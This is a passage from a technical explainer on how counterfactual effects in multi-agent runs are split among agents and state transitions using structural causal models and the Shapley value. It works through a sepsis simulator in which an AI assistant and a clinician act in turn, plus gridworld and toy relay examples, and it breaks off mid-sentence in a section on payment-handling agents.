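# How the Shapley value divides a counterfactual effect among agents and states

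## Counterfactual effects, coalitions and the Shapley value

When several people or machines act in turn and the result is bad, an investigator can choose one action and estimate how much better the result would have been if that action had been different. Counterfactual effect decomposition then divides this difference among the agents who acted afterwards and the changes in the environment that followed, assigning a number to each. It combines causal models, from statistics and computer science, with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group produces together.

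*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simulated intensive-care patient who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI assistant recommends one of eight treatments, built from antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation, and a clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or recovers enough to be discharged earlier. In the run the paper examines, treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of antibiotics and ventilation. Had the clinician instead given antibiotics and vasopressors, treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

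That is a large effect, but the figure alone doesn't show why the override would have helped. The vasopressors might have stabilised the patient. Or the patient's changed readings might have led the AI to recommend something else at step 11, which the clinician would have accepted and which would have saved the patient. *Agent-Specific Effects*, an earlier paper by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), makes the same point with a single round of treatment. The AI suggests one treatment, the patient does badly, and a different suggestion turns out to have a high counterfactual effect. The other treatment may be no better for the patient; suggesting it may only have provoked a different response from the clinician. An auditor who blamed the AI for the whole effect would then be blaming it for something the clinician did. The auditor therefore needs to know which agents and states the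 effect passes through. In the step-10 case, a little under half of it passes through the two agents' later actions and the rest through the patient's condition.

### From a recorded run to a counterfactual

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, from the initial state $s_0$ to the final state $s_h$. A state contains everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For the simulated patient, it consists of heart rate, systolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation, glucose level and whether the patient has diabetes. Each agent $i$ has a policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, the probability that it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agents jointly take the actions $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. This model is a multi-agent Markov decision process, where "Markov"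 means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

Triantafyllou and colleagues trained the clinician's policy on the sepsis simulator's true transition probabilities and the AI's policy on deliberately altered ones, in which antibiotics work better and vasopressors work worse than they do in the simulator. The AI therefore recommends vasopressors less often than the clinician would, which fits what happened at step 10.

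Transition probabilities and policies are enough to forecast a new run. They are not enough to reason about an old one, because a counterfactual question concerns this patient, with whatever good or bad luck this patient had, and a bare probability has no place to store the luck. A structural causal model provides one. It replaces each probability with a deterministic equation plus a noise term $U$ that carries everything random about that variable:

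$$S_t := f^{S_t}(S_{t-1}, \mathbf{A}_{t-1}, U^{S_t}), \qquad A_{i,t} := f^{A_{i,t}}(S_t, U^{A_{i,t}}).$$

The noise terms are unobserved and assumed to be independent of one another. Given values for all of them, the equations determine exactly one trajectory. The notation $\tau(X)$ means the value of the variable $X$ in the trajectory $\tau$.

An intervention replaces one equation in the model and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention, written $do(A_{i,t} := a_{i,t})$, sets the variable to a constant. For example, it can set the clinician's action at step 10 to "override" regardless of what the policy would have chosen. A natural intervention sets the variable to the value it would have taken under some other intervention. For example, it can make the AI recommend at step 11 what it would have recommended after an override at step 10, in a model where no override takes place.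 No hospital could run that experiment, but an analyst can make the substitution in the equations and use it to send an effect through one agent while blocking its other routes.

Now let $Y$ be the outcome and $Y_{a_{i,t}}$ the value it takes under the hard intervention. The total counterfactual effect (TCFE) of the alternative action is the expected outcome under that action, given the recorded run, minus the recorded outcome:

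$$\mathrm{TCFE}_{a_{i,t},\,\tau(A_{i,t})}(Y \mid \tau) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau\,] - \tau(Y).$$

The condition "given $\tau$" makes the quantity counterfactual by restricting the expectation to noise values that could have produced the recorded run. Without this condition, comparing the two actions over all possible noise would give the average effect of the treatment on patients in general, not its effect on the patient who died. An expectation is still necessary because the record only partly determines the noise. It shows how this patient reacted to ventilation but leaves some doubt about how the same patient would have reacted to vasopressors. With success coded as 1 and failure as 0, the TCFE in the sepsis case is 0.82 − 0 = 0.82.

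For checking definitions by hand a much smaller system is handier. Call it the relay example. An operator chooses $x$, which is 0 or 1. A relay passes the choice on, $p = x$. An executor acts on what it receives, $e = p$. The outcome is

$$Y = 10e + 4x + 6ex.$$

There is no noise. In the recorded run, the operator chose $x = 0$, so $p = 0$, $e = 0$ and $Y = 0$. Had $x$ been 1, the relay would have sent 1, the executor would have done 1, and $Y$ would have been 10 + 4 + 6 = 20. The TCFE of the operator's alternative choice is therefore 20.

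In $Y$, the operator's choice adds 4 whatever anyone does later, and the executor's action adds 10 by itself. The remaining 6 is added only when both $x$ and $e$ are 1, and it isn't obvious whom to credit for it. The relay's $p$ has no term in $Y$, but if the relay had kept sending 0, the executor would also have done 0 and $Y$ would have been only 4.

### Sharing what a group produces

Game theorists encountered the problem of the ownerless 6 long before anyone applied it to causal effects. *Advances in Value Theory* (1990) gives the standard definition of a coalition game as a finite set $N$ of players and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset of them, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. Each subset is a coalition, and its number is the coalition's worth. Player $j$'s marginal contribution to a coalition $S$ is the change in worth when $j$ joins, $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$.

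Suppose two players have $v(1) = 2$, $v(2) = 4$ and $v(12) = 10$. Crediting each player with their worth alone assigns 2 and 4, which leaves 4 of the 10 unassigned. Crediting each with what the pair would lose without them assigns 10 − 4 = 6 to player 1 and 10 − 2 = 8 to player 2, which total 14, more than the 10 available. Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the sepsis simulator. For 8,728 alternative actions, they measured the effect that runs through the clinician alone and the effect that runs through the AI alone. The two did not add up to the effect through both agents, with discrepancies of up to 95%.

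The Shapley value avoids both errors by letting the players arrive one at a time and averaging over the orders of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2, then 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 6 |

The scores are 4 and 6. They sum to 10 because, in each order, the contributions add up from zero to the worth of the full group. With two players, the Shapley value gives each player its worth alone plus half of the joint surplus (here 2 + 2 and 4 + 2).

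For more players the recipe is the same. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, puts the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and defines a player's value as the expected marginal contribution to whoever came before. Grouping the orders by the set $S$ of predecessors gives the usual formula for $n$ players:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

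The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede player $j$ in a random order. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ meet this condition, because the players before $j$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after $j$ in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. With three players, $j$ arrives first with probability 1/3, last with probability 1/3, and second with probability 1/6 for each of the two possible predecessors. The Shapley value is the only rule that gives a single solution and meets a short list of conditions, including that the scores sum to the worth of the whole group.

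One of Shapley's own examples is a market in gloves. Suppose two people own a right glove each and a third owns a left glove. A pair is worth $1 and an odd glove is worthless, so nobody can earn anything alone. Removing either right-glove owner from the full group also changes nothing, because the remaining two still have a pair, even though a pair requires one of the right gloves. Of the six orders in which the three could arrive, a given right-glove owner completes a pair in only one, when she comes second after the left-glove owner. The left-glove owner completes a pair in the four orders in which she does not arrive first. The Shapley value is therefore 1/6 for each right-glove owner and 2/3 for the left-glove owner. Under perfect competition the price of right gloves would fall to zero, but the Shapley value gives their owners a small share because each can complete a pair when the other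 is absent.

Unlike the glove owners, a fourth person who has no glove adds nothing to any coalition. A player whose marginal contribution is zero in every coalition is called a null player. A null player's Shapley value is zero because every term in the formula's sum is zero. Each right-glove owner adds nothing to most coalitions, but she adds value when she joins the left-glove owner alone, and that one case is enough to keep her from being a null player.

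However, a player with a score of zero is not necessarily null. If the pair in the two-player game is worth 2 instead of 10, player 1 adds 2 when arriving first and takes away 2 when arriving second, so its average contribution is zero. The same cancellation could occur in a causal setting, because one agent's changed behaviour may help in some coalitions and do harm in others.

Shapley had bargaining and markets in mind. In his 1967 paper, $v(S)$ is what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the others do, and the players measure utility on a common scale and can transfer it. The formula can be used without these assumptions. For a counterfactual effect, the players are the agents in the recorded run, and $v(S)$ is the change in the outcome when the agents in $S$ alter their later actions and all others do not. This definition leaves open whether the agents in $S$ take actions worked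 out in advance or react to what they see, and the formula works with either version of $v$. Much of what is good or bad about the resulting scores comes from this choice rather than from the averaging.

### Where the method came from

Shapley introduced the value in 1953. An encyclopedia entry, *Shapley Value* (2017), describes it as an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects, meaning how much taking part in a game is worth, judged before anyone plays it. When applied to counterfactual effects, it instead divides the effect after the fact, for a single run that went wrong.

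The causal half goes back to mediation analysis, the study of how an effect travels through intermediate variables. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl 2013, first presented at a conference in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects the disease or how well the drug works. Pearl isolates the drug's direct effect by giving the patient the drug but holding the aspirin at the level this patient would have taken without the drug. He isolates the effect through the aspirin by withholding the drug and supplying the aspirin the patient would have taken under treatment. The second step was the advance, because holding variables constant cannot remove a direct influence. It is also a natural intervention of the kind described above.

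An example in Pearl's paper shows why such splits need care. A patient takes aspirin only if treated, and the drug works only when aspirin is present. With the aspirin held at its untreated level of zero, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin without the drug also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment cures the patient. The 6 in the relay example is a milder case of the same problem, because it requires both $x$ and $e$.

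Mediation analysis usually sorts effects by the paths they take through the causal graph. This becomes unworkable in a long sequence of decisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that the number of paths from an action to the outcome can grow exponentially, and that many of them have no clear meaning for someone who wants to know what happened. In their earlier paper on agent-specific effects, they instead measured how much of an effect passes through a chosen set of agents. They did not give each agent a share, and named a full decomposition over agents and states as the natural next step. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) provides that decomposition. The paper, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, is the published version of the preprint with the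 step-10 override. It separates the agents' part of the TCFE from the states' part, divides the agents' part with the Shapley value, and divides the states' part according to how much of the uncertainty about it each state accounts for.

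## Estimating what would have happened

Estimating a TCFE requires a way to replay the recorded run and an assumption that data cannot confirm.

### Replaying the run with the same luck

Pearl's standard procedure for counterfactuals has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. First, the analyst infers which noise values could have produced the recorded run and samples one set according to their probabilities given that run. Next, she changes the studied action. She then replays the run through the structural equations with the sampled noise and computes the outcome. Averaging the outcomes over many repetitions gives $\mathbb{E}[Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau]$, and subtracting the recorded outcome from this average gives the TCFE.

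The first step is fairly easy because a trajectory contains every state and action. If the noise terms are independent, each one depends only on the recorded values of its own variable and that variable's direct causes, so the analyst can infer the terms one at a time. The replay matches the record exactly until the studied action. After that, the equations compute states and actions from the new inputs and the inferred noise.

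Triantafyllou and colleagues drew 100 noise samples for each effect, so an estimate of 0.82 from these 100 replays has a standard error of about 0.04. In the sepsis experiments of their earlier paper, whose set-up the later one closely follows, they measured the outcome at the step where the recorded patient died. A replay therefore counts as a success if the patient would not have died at that step, even if the patient would not have fully recovered.

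Replaying a run also requires the agents, or good models of them, because they have to act in states that never occurred. In one experiment with a language model as planner, its responses took up more than 90% of the time needed to sample a counterfactual run.

An agent-specific effect (ASE) takes more work than a TCFE. It is the change in the outcome when a chosen set of agents takes its counterfactual later actions, while the studied action and all other agents' later actions stay as recorded. The analyst can't insert the counterfactual actions until she knows what they are, so the algorithm runs the model twice for each noise sample:

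1. It makes the alternative action, replays the run and stores what every agent does afterwards.
2. With the same noise, it restores the recorded action and replays the run again. The chosen agents now take their stored actions and the others take their recorded ones. The states follow from the equations, and the algorithm notes the outcome.

The estimate is the average outcome of the second pass minus the recorded outcome. Both passes must use the same noise, because a fresh draw would mix the effect of the changed actions with the effect of a different patient.

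The relay example has no noise, so one sample is enough. Finding the effect through the executor takes two passes. The first sets $x = 1$ and stores $e = 1$. The second resets $x$ to 0, keeps the relay at its recorded $p = 0$ and forces $e = 1$. The outcome is 10, so the executor-specific effect is 10, half of the TCFE.

### Why data alone do not fix the answer

Suppose a patient received treatment A and died. The hospital knows that A and B each save half of all such patients. Would B have saved this one? At least three models fit what the hospital knows:

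| How survival under A relates to survival under B | Chance that B would have saved this patient |
|---|---|
| The same patients survive under both | 0 |
| The two are unrelated | 1/2 |
| Those who die under A are the ones who survive under B | 1 |

Each model predicts 50% survival under either treatment, so a trial of any size cannot show which model is right. To find out, someone would have to give both treatments to the same patient in the same circumstances.

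Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if all models with the same causal graph and the same observed probabilities give it the same value. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that agent-specific effects are not identifiable in general, even with experimental data. Even the average agent-specific effect over all possible runs is unidentifiable if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. Computing it requires two values of the state right after the action, and no single run contains both. The chosen agents must react to the value that the alternative action would have produced, while the environment continues from the value that the reference action produced. In mediation analysis, a variable in this position is called a "recanting witness".

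### Noise monotonicity

An assumption has to fill the gap. Triantafyllou and colleagues use noise monotonicity, which requires an ordering of each variable's possible values. For a variable with equation $f$, any values $pa$ of its direct causes and any two noise values $u_1 < u_2$, it requires

$$f(pa, u_1) \leq f(pa, u_2).$$

The assumption means that higher noise never lowers the variable, whatever values its causes take. The noise therefore acts as a rank that carries over from one situation to another. A patient whose blood pressure was in the bottom third of possible results under one treatment would also have been in the bottom third under another. For the patient in the table, only the first row fits the assumption, so B would not have helped.

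Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that agent-specific effects are identifiable if the noise terms are independent and every variable is noise-monotonic in some known ordering. Their proof rests on a formula for the probability that a variable $X$ would take the value $x^1$ under causes $pa^1$, the value $x^2$ under causes $pa^2$, and so on, all with the same noise:

$$P\Bigl(\bigwedge_i X_{pa^i} = x^i\Bigr) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \min_i P(X \leq x^i \mid pa^i) - \max_i P(X < x^i \mid pa^i)\Bigr).$$

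Under each set of causes, a value of $X$ corresponds to an interval of noise values. The formula measures how much these intervals overlap, and every term on its right-hand side comes from observed probabilities.

The noise-monotonicity assumption excludes no multi-agent Markov decision process. If the noise $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $f(pa, u)$ is the smallest value $v$ for which $P(X \leq v \mid pa) \geq u$, then $f$ is noise-monotonic and reproduces the original transition probabilities and policies exactly. An analyst can therefore build a model without knowing the true equations. If the real system is noise-monotonic in the same orderings, the two-pass algorithm applied to this model gives unbiased estimates.

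But the construction works for any ordering, so the data cannot show which ordering is right or whether the assumption holds. The assumption substantially restricts which counterfactuals are possible. For a binary outcome and two treatments, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that noise monotonicity implies an older condition, also called monotonicity: if one treatment has a higher average survival rate, no patient who would die with that treatment would survive with the other. A treatment that saves many patients but kills a few through side effects violates this condition, even though the survival rates are consistent with it.

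Unlike blood pressure, treatments have no natural order, and there is no medical basis for ranking antibiotics above or below ventilation. The noise terms can also be dependent. If the clinician and the AI both respond to a symptom missing from the recorded state, their noise terms are correlated and the theorem no longer applies. The earlier paper leaves that case to future work.

### One penalty under two assumptions

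A single random event can show how much the assumption matters. Triantafyllou and colleagues also use a gridworld, a map on which two simulated actors deliver coloured objects and receive random penalties for crossing coloured cells. In the recorded run, one actor carries a pink object over pink cells. In the counterfactual run, it picks up a green object and crosses green cells. The numbers that follow are this reference's own calculations, based on the paper's penalty distributions and printed runs.

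At step 12, the actor received a penalty of −25. With a pink object on a pink cell, the possible penalties are −25, −15 and −5, all equally likely. The actor received the worst of the three, so the noise was between 0 and 1/3. In the counterfactual run, the actor is on a green cell at that step, where the penalties −15, −10 and −5 have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Penalty on the green cell | Noise that produces it | Overlap with the lowest third | Probability given the record |
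|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| −10 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.133 | 0.4 |
| −5 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the overlap divided by 1/3. The expected penalty is −13, compared with −10 for an actor about whom nothing is known. The paper shows two sampled counterfactual runs in which the actor carries the green object. At this step, the penalty is −15 in one and −10 in the other.

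*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), a paper on training agents, instead assumes that the noise is independent whenever the causes differ. If a variable's causes in the replay match the record, the replay reuses the recorded value. Otherwise it draws a new one. If the replay later returns to a recorded state, the recorded values can apply again. In the gridworld, green and pink cells count as different causes, so the actor's bad luck at step 12 doesn't affect the counterfactual, and the expected penalty is −10.

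The difference between the two assumptions' estimates grows as the actor crosses four green cells. At the first, both give −10 because the record contains no random penalty for that step. At the other three, noise monotonicity gives −13, −13.75 and −14.5, while independent noise gives −10 each time. With the other actor's penalties kept as recorded, the effect of picking up the green object on total undiscounted reward is about 20 under noise monotonicity and about 31 under independent noise.

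Li and colleagues defend their assumption on the grounds that it constrains only the causal representation, not the decision process, since independent uniform noise can generate any distribution. This is also true of noise monotonicity, so it gives no reason to prefer −10 to −13. The choice matters less in their setting, because an agent's best policy depends only on the transition probabilities and rewards. But someone explaining why a particular run failed has to decide whether bad luck would have persisted. Independent noise is the right model if chance operates separately in each cell, but if a patient's frailty affects the response to every treatment, it discards information about that patient that the explanation needs.

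### How wrong the estimates can be

Measuring the error caused by a wrong assumption requires a system whose true equations are known, so Triantafyllou and colleagues built one called Graph. Six agents start at a single node and move through three layers of three nodes to three final nodes. They succeed if two agents arrive at each final node. After a random first move, agent $i$ moves at random with probability $0.05i$, which is 5% for the first agent and 30% for the sixth. Otherwise it follows a shared rule that sends agents away from crowded nodes. From 500 failed runs, the researchers kept the 854 alternative actions with a TCFE of at least 0.75 and computed the correct agent-specific effects for 31 combinations of agents.

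They first gave the algorithm wrong policies, replacing each agent's probability of a random move with a value drawn from a range around the true one. With errors of up to 0.05, they judged the estimates still "good enough", especially where the true effect was small. That is fairly reassuring, because an error of 0.05 is as large as the first agent's true probability.

The researchers had built the agents' moves to be noise-monotonic in the order up, down, straight. Using a different ordering did more damage and could produce large errors. The reverse of the true ordering did relatively little harm, which they call interesting but do not explain. The identification formula offers a possible reason. Reversing an ordering swaps high noise for low noise but leaves every overlap unchanged, so in theory the counterfactuals are the same, and the remaining error presumably comes from sampling.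 The six possible orderings of three moves form three pairs, each an ordering and its reverse, so only two of the pairs should give wrong counterfactuals.

In the sepsis simulator, nobody knows the true equations, and the orderings are a choice. Both papers repeated their sepsis experiments with five other randomly selected sets of orderings and reached similar conclusions. For example, under every set, the part of the effect that runs through the clinician shrinks as the clinician's trust in the AI grows.

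This evidence is limited. The results are averages over thousands of alternative actions, so errors in opposite directions cancel, but an auditor usually has to explain a single action. Part of the pattern also cannot depend on the orderings. A clinician who never overrides the AI does the same thing in the recorded run and in the replay, so the effect through her is zero under any ordering. Five sets are also a small sample, since the eight treatments alone can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

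Triantafyllou and colleagues could compute the true counterfactual distribution for the gridworld directly, and the correct values fell within the standard errors of their estimates, which came from five repetitions with different random seeds. This result supports the sampling procedure but does not test the assumption of noise monotonicity, because they had designed the penalties to be noise-monotonic in numerical order. In the sepsis simulator, they repeated every estimate with ten seeds and found little variation apart from a few outliers. This also supports the sampling procedure but not the assumption, because wrong orderings would cause the same error in all ten repetitions.

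### Ranges instead of single numbers

An analyst who cannot defend any ordering can report the range of answers that the observed probabilities allow. For the green cell at step 12, the expected penalty could be anything from −13 to −7 (again this reference's own calculation). It is −13 if bad luck on pink cells goes with bad luck on green ones, and −7 if it goes with good luck on green ones. Noise monotonicity therefore gives one extreme of the range here, while independent noise gives the midpoint. Over the whole route, the effect of picking up the green object lies between about 20 and 42, so it would have raised the expected reward under every model that fits the probabilities.

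Such ranges are harder to find when there are many states. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats the unknown as a probability distribution over mechanisms, each of which fixes the next state for every combination of state and action. With $|S|$ states and $k$ such combinations, there are $|S|^k$ mechanisms, which is soon too many to search. The paper instead derives formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability of each transition. It narrows the range with a form of monotonicity that differs from noise monotonicity, and with counterfactual stability, which Oberst and Sontag proposed in 2019. Under stability, the recorded result changes to another only if the new circumstances make the other result more likely relative to the recorded one. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that stability alone does not single out one answer.

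These formulas still take the transition probabilities as known, but a hospital would have to estimate them from patient records. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) computes bounds that hold for every process in a set of possible decision processes. These bounds can't be tighter than the bounds for any one process in the set, so allowing for estimation error tends to widen the range. Both papers bound the environment's transitions, but an agent-specific effect would also need bounds on what each agent would have done.

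Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using bounds to extend their decomposition to cases where the assumption fails, but the scores would then lose "efficiency", the game theorists' term for summing exactly to the total. Suppose an effect of 10 runs through two agents, and the models that fit the data split it as 3 and 7, as 5 and 5, or as 7 and 3. Each agent's score then ranges from 3 to 7. The lower ends sum to 6 and the upper ends to 14, although the two scores sum to 10 in every model. Separate ranges don't show that a low score for one agent implies a high score for the other. The analyst could report the full set of possible splits to keep that information, but she would no longer have one number for each agent.

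## Splitting the effect between agents and state transitions

Once an analyst has settled on a model that gives a single TCFE, she can ask how much of it comes through the agents' later actions. For the override at step 10, she could keep the recorded treatment but have the clinician and the AI act from then on as they would have after the override. Or she could make the override and have both repeat their recorded decisions. The two resulting effects need not add up to the TCFE, so they don't generally divide it into an agents' part and an environment's part.

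### Four replays of one run

Either replay is determined by two settings: whether the studied action is the recorded one or the alternative, and whether all later actions are the recorded ones or the counterfactual ones. In the relay example, the operator's choice is the studied action, and the relay and the executor take the later actions.

| Studied action | Later actions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
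| Recorded | Recorded | 0 |
| Recorded | Counterfactual | 10 |
| Alternative | Recorded | 4 |
| Alternative | Counterfactual | 20 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues define three effects as differences between these outcomes:

- The total agent-specific effect (tot-ASE) is the agent-specific effect when the chosen set contains all agents. The analyst restores the recorded action, inserts everyone's counterfactual later actions and subtracts the recorded outcome. In the relay example, this gives 10 − 0 = 10.
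- The state-specific effect (SSE) is the effect of the alternative action when all later actions are held at their recorded values, here 4 − 0 = 4.
- The reverse state-specific effect (r-SSE) starts from the full counterfactual run. The analyst undoes the alternative action's influence on the states but keeps all the counterfactual later actions. The outcome falls from 20 to 10, so the r-SSE is −10.

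The agents' part of the effect also depends on state transitions. Agents in this model react only to the state, so the override can change the AI's recommendation at step 11 only by first changing the patient's readings. That route counts towards the tot-ASE because it passes through a later action. The states' part covers routes that pass through no later action, such as when vasopressors raise the patient's blood pressure and the higher pressure keeps the patient alive.

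### The decomposition theorem

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{TCFE} = \text{tot-ASE} - \text{r-SSE}.$$

Let $Y_I$ be the outcome when the studied action is the recorded one and every agent takes its counterfactual later actions. The proof adds and subtracts the expected value of $Y_I$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau] - \tau(Y) = \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - \tau(Y)\bigr)}_{\text{tot-ASE}} - \underbrace{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y_I \mid \tau] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{a_{i,t}} \mid \tau]\bigr)}_{\text{r-SSE}}.$$

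In the relay example, this is 10 − (−10) = 20. The r-SSE is subtracted because it measures what is lost when the influence on the states is undone. The states' contribution is therefore −r-SSE = 10, and the agents contribute the other 10.

The proof uses no property of the agents or the environment. Any quantity added and subtracted in this way would cancel, so the exactness of the decomposition is no evidence that $Y_I$ was the right quantity to insert. In the gridworld experiment, which Triantafyllou and colleagues report as empirical validation of the theorem, the parts had to sum to the total because the r-SSE was computed as the difference between two estimated returns that were also used to compute the tot-ASE and the TCFE.

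They present the theorem as an extension of a result by Pearl on direct and indirect effects. The agents' later actions take the place of the aspirin in his example, and "direct" means by any route that avoids those actions. Pearl's theorem has two equations, however. With TE for the total effect, NIE for the natural indirect effect, NDE for the natural direct effect, and $x^*$ and $x$ for the reference and alternative values, they are

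$$\mathrm{TE}(x, x^*) = \mathrm{NIE}(x, x^*) - \mathrm{NDE}(x^*, x),$$
$$\mathrm{TE}(x, x^*) = \mathrm{NDE}(x, x^*) - \mathrm{NIE}(x^*, x).$$

Triantafyllou and colleagues carry over only the equation that starts with the indirect effect. The choice of equation makes no difference in a linear model, because reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, and both equations reduce to the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

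### Where the interaction goes

The relay example is not linear. Its tot-ASE and SSE sum to 14, and the missing 6 is the term $6ex$. Mediation analysts call such a remainder the mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes it as one component of a four-way decomposition by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. It equals the total effect minus both the effect of the action with the mediator held at its recorded value and the effect of the mediator's change with the action left as recorded. For the relay, this is the TCFE minus the SSE and the tot-ASE, or 20 − 4 − 10 = 6.

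The rest of this subsection is this reference's own analysis. Subtracting the definitions shows that −r-SSE equals the SSE plus the interaction, so the theorem assigns the whole interaction to the states, whereas Pearl's other equation assigns it to the agents. That equation starts with the SSE, which gives the states 4. The agents then respond while the alternative action stays in place, which raises the outcome from 4 to 20 and gives the agents 16.

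| Order | Agents | States | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first (the theorem) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| States first | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Average of the two | 13 | 7 | 20 |

The average is the Shapley value of a game with two players, "later actions" and "state transitions". It gives each player half of the interaction, which assumes that the two should be treated symmetrically. No single replay of the run produces a difference of 13 or 7.

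The order can matter far more than this. In Pearl's aspirin example, neither the drug nor the aspirin does anything alone, so one order credits the entire cure to the drug and the other credits it to the aspirin. In the gridworld, the order even changes the signs. Penalties there are much larger when the colour of an actor's object doesn't match the cell. The studied action is the choice of object, and the later actions include the route. Under noise monotonicity, the paper's penalty distributions imply these expected totals for the actor's random penalties:

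| Object | Cells crossed | Expected penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | Pink (recorded run) | −100 |
| Pink | Green | −182.5 |
| Green | Pink | −280 |
| Green | Green (counterfactual run) | −51.25 |

The whole change saves 48.75. With agents first, the later actions get −82.5, because the new route is worse for a pink object, and the states get +131.25. With states first, the states get −180, because a green object on the old route is disastrous, and the later actions get +228.75 for avoiding that outcome. The agents' response therefore appears harmful in the first split and helpful in the second, and both descriptions are accurate. The benefit comes from matching the object to the route, so the value of each change depends on whether the other has already been made. Including the delivery rewards changes the sizes of these effects but not their signs.

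### Choosing an order

Writing about mediation in general, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, argue that the existence of two splits exposes a hidden assumption in the question, that the total consists of two parts that don't interact, so they don't consider it a defect. In their running example, a college preparation programme may work partly by raising students' self-awareness. They let the research question decide which effect to start with. A researcher who takes the direct effect for granted and asks whether there is also a mediated one should start with the direct effect. One who takes the mediated effect for granted and asks whether there is also a direct one should start with the mediated effect. If neither question has priority, they recommend reporting both splits.

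For agents, the theorem's order suits an auditor who assumes that the agents' reactions mattered and wants to know whether the action also helped in some other way. The states-first order is for an auditor who knows that the treatment was good for the patient and wonders whether the reactions added anything. Triantafyllou and colleagues offer their split as a general explanation of an effect, which seems closest to the case in which Nguyen and colleagues would report both splits. Nguyen and colleagues had also not come across a methodological paper that gave only the indirect-first split, as the theorem does.

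The later steps of the method work with either order. The Shapley value can divide either 16 or 10 among the agents, but to divide 16, every coalition must be evaluated with the alternative action in place. The states-first order needs only one more replay, with the alternative action and the recorded later actions. Since those actions are already in the record, the analyst doesn't have to query any agent. She could then report 10 for the agents, 4 for the states and 6 for the interaction. This gives up a clean two-way split, but it shows the reader how much depends on the order.

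Sometimes the order does not matter. In a second gridworld experiment, Triantafyllou and colleagues changed an earlier action, so that the planner, a language model that instructs the two actors, tells the actor to pick up the green object. The total effect is the same as when the actor picks it up unprompted, but the SSE and r-SSE are both zero because the planner can affect the environment only through the actors. The interaction is therefore also zero, and either order assigns the whole effect to the agents. The choice of object thus counts toward the environment's share when the analyst studies the pickup, but toward the agents' share when she studies the instruction one step earlier. Because the split describes only the routes from one chosen action, it does not permanently divide the run into human, machine and environmental causes.

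### The split for the sepsis patient

For the override at step 10, the estimated tot-ASE is 0.374 and −r-SSE is 0.446, or 45.6% and 54.4% of the TCFE of 0.82. If the patient had received ventilation at step 10, as recorded, and the clinician and the AI had then acted as they would have after the override, treatment would have had a 37.4% chance of success. Giving the vasopressors as well would have raised the chance to 82%.

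These two figures don't determine the split under the states-first order. The recorded outcome is 0, so the SSE is the chance that the override would have worked with all later treatments unchanged, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The agents' part under that order could therefore be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.82.

This matters for assigning blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician might be expected to foresee how her action affects the patient but not how the AI will respond, especially if she has never worked with that version of the model. On their figures, she would then bear 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it. This consists of the 54.4% that runs through the patient's condition and her own share of the agents' part. However, the 54.4% includes any benefit that the vasopressors would have had only in combination with the AI's changed recommendations, and she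 couldn't foresee that benefit without foreseeing the recommendations. For blame based on foresight, the states-first order looks like the better starting point, because its states' part contains only what the override would have achieved if nobody had reacted to it.

### Dividing a loss between decisions and faults

The same issue arises with automated agents that handle payment problems, which Sharma (2026) studies in *CausalLoss-Fin*. An agent might close a case because a payment appears pending, when it had settled minutes earlier and the settlement message was lost. The experiments simulate a merchant whose payment processor, ledger, business software and bank feed receive messages that can be delayed, duplicated, dropped or reordered. The agents are deterministic procedures, not language models, so a replay with one message restored differs from the original run only because of that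 message.

The environment plays a different role here than in the sepsis case. The states' part of a TCFE is what the studied action itself did to the patient, whereas a dropped message is a separate fault that nobody's action caused. But the algebra is similar. Sharma compares each agent's policy with a reference policy, the best one that uses no privileged information. Let $L_1$ be the loss that the agent's policy actually made, $L_2$ its loss in the same case with every fault repaired, and $L_3$ the reference policy's loss in that repaired case. Sharma's split then amounts to

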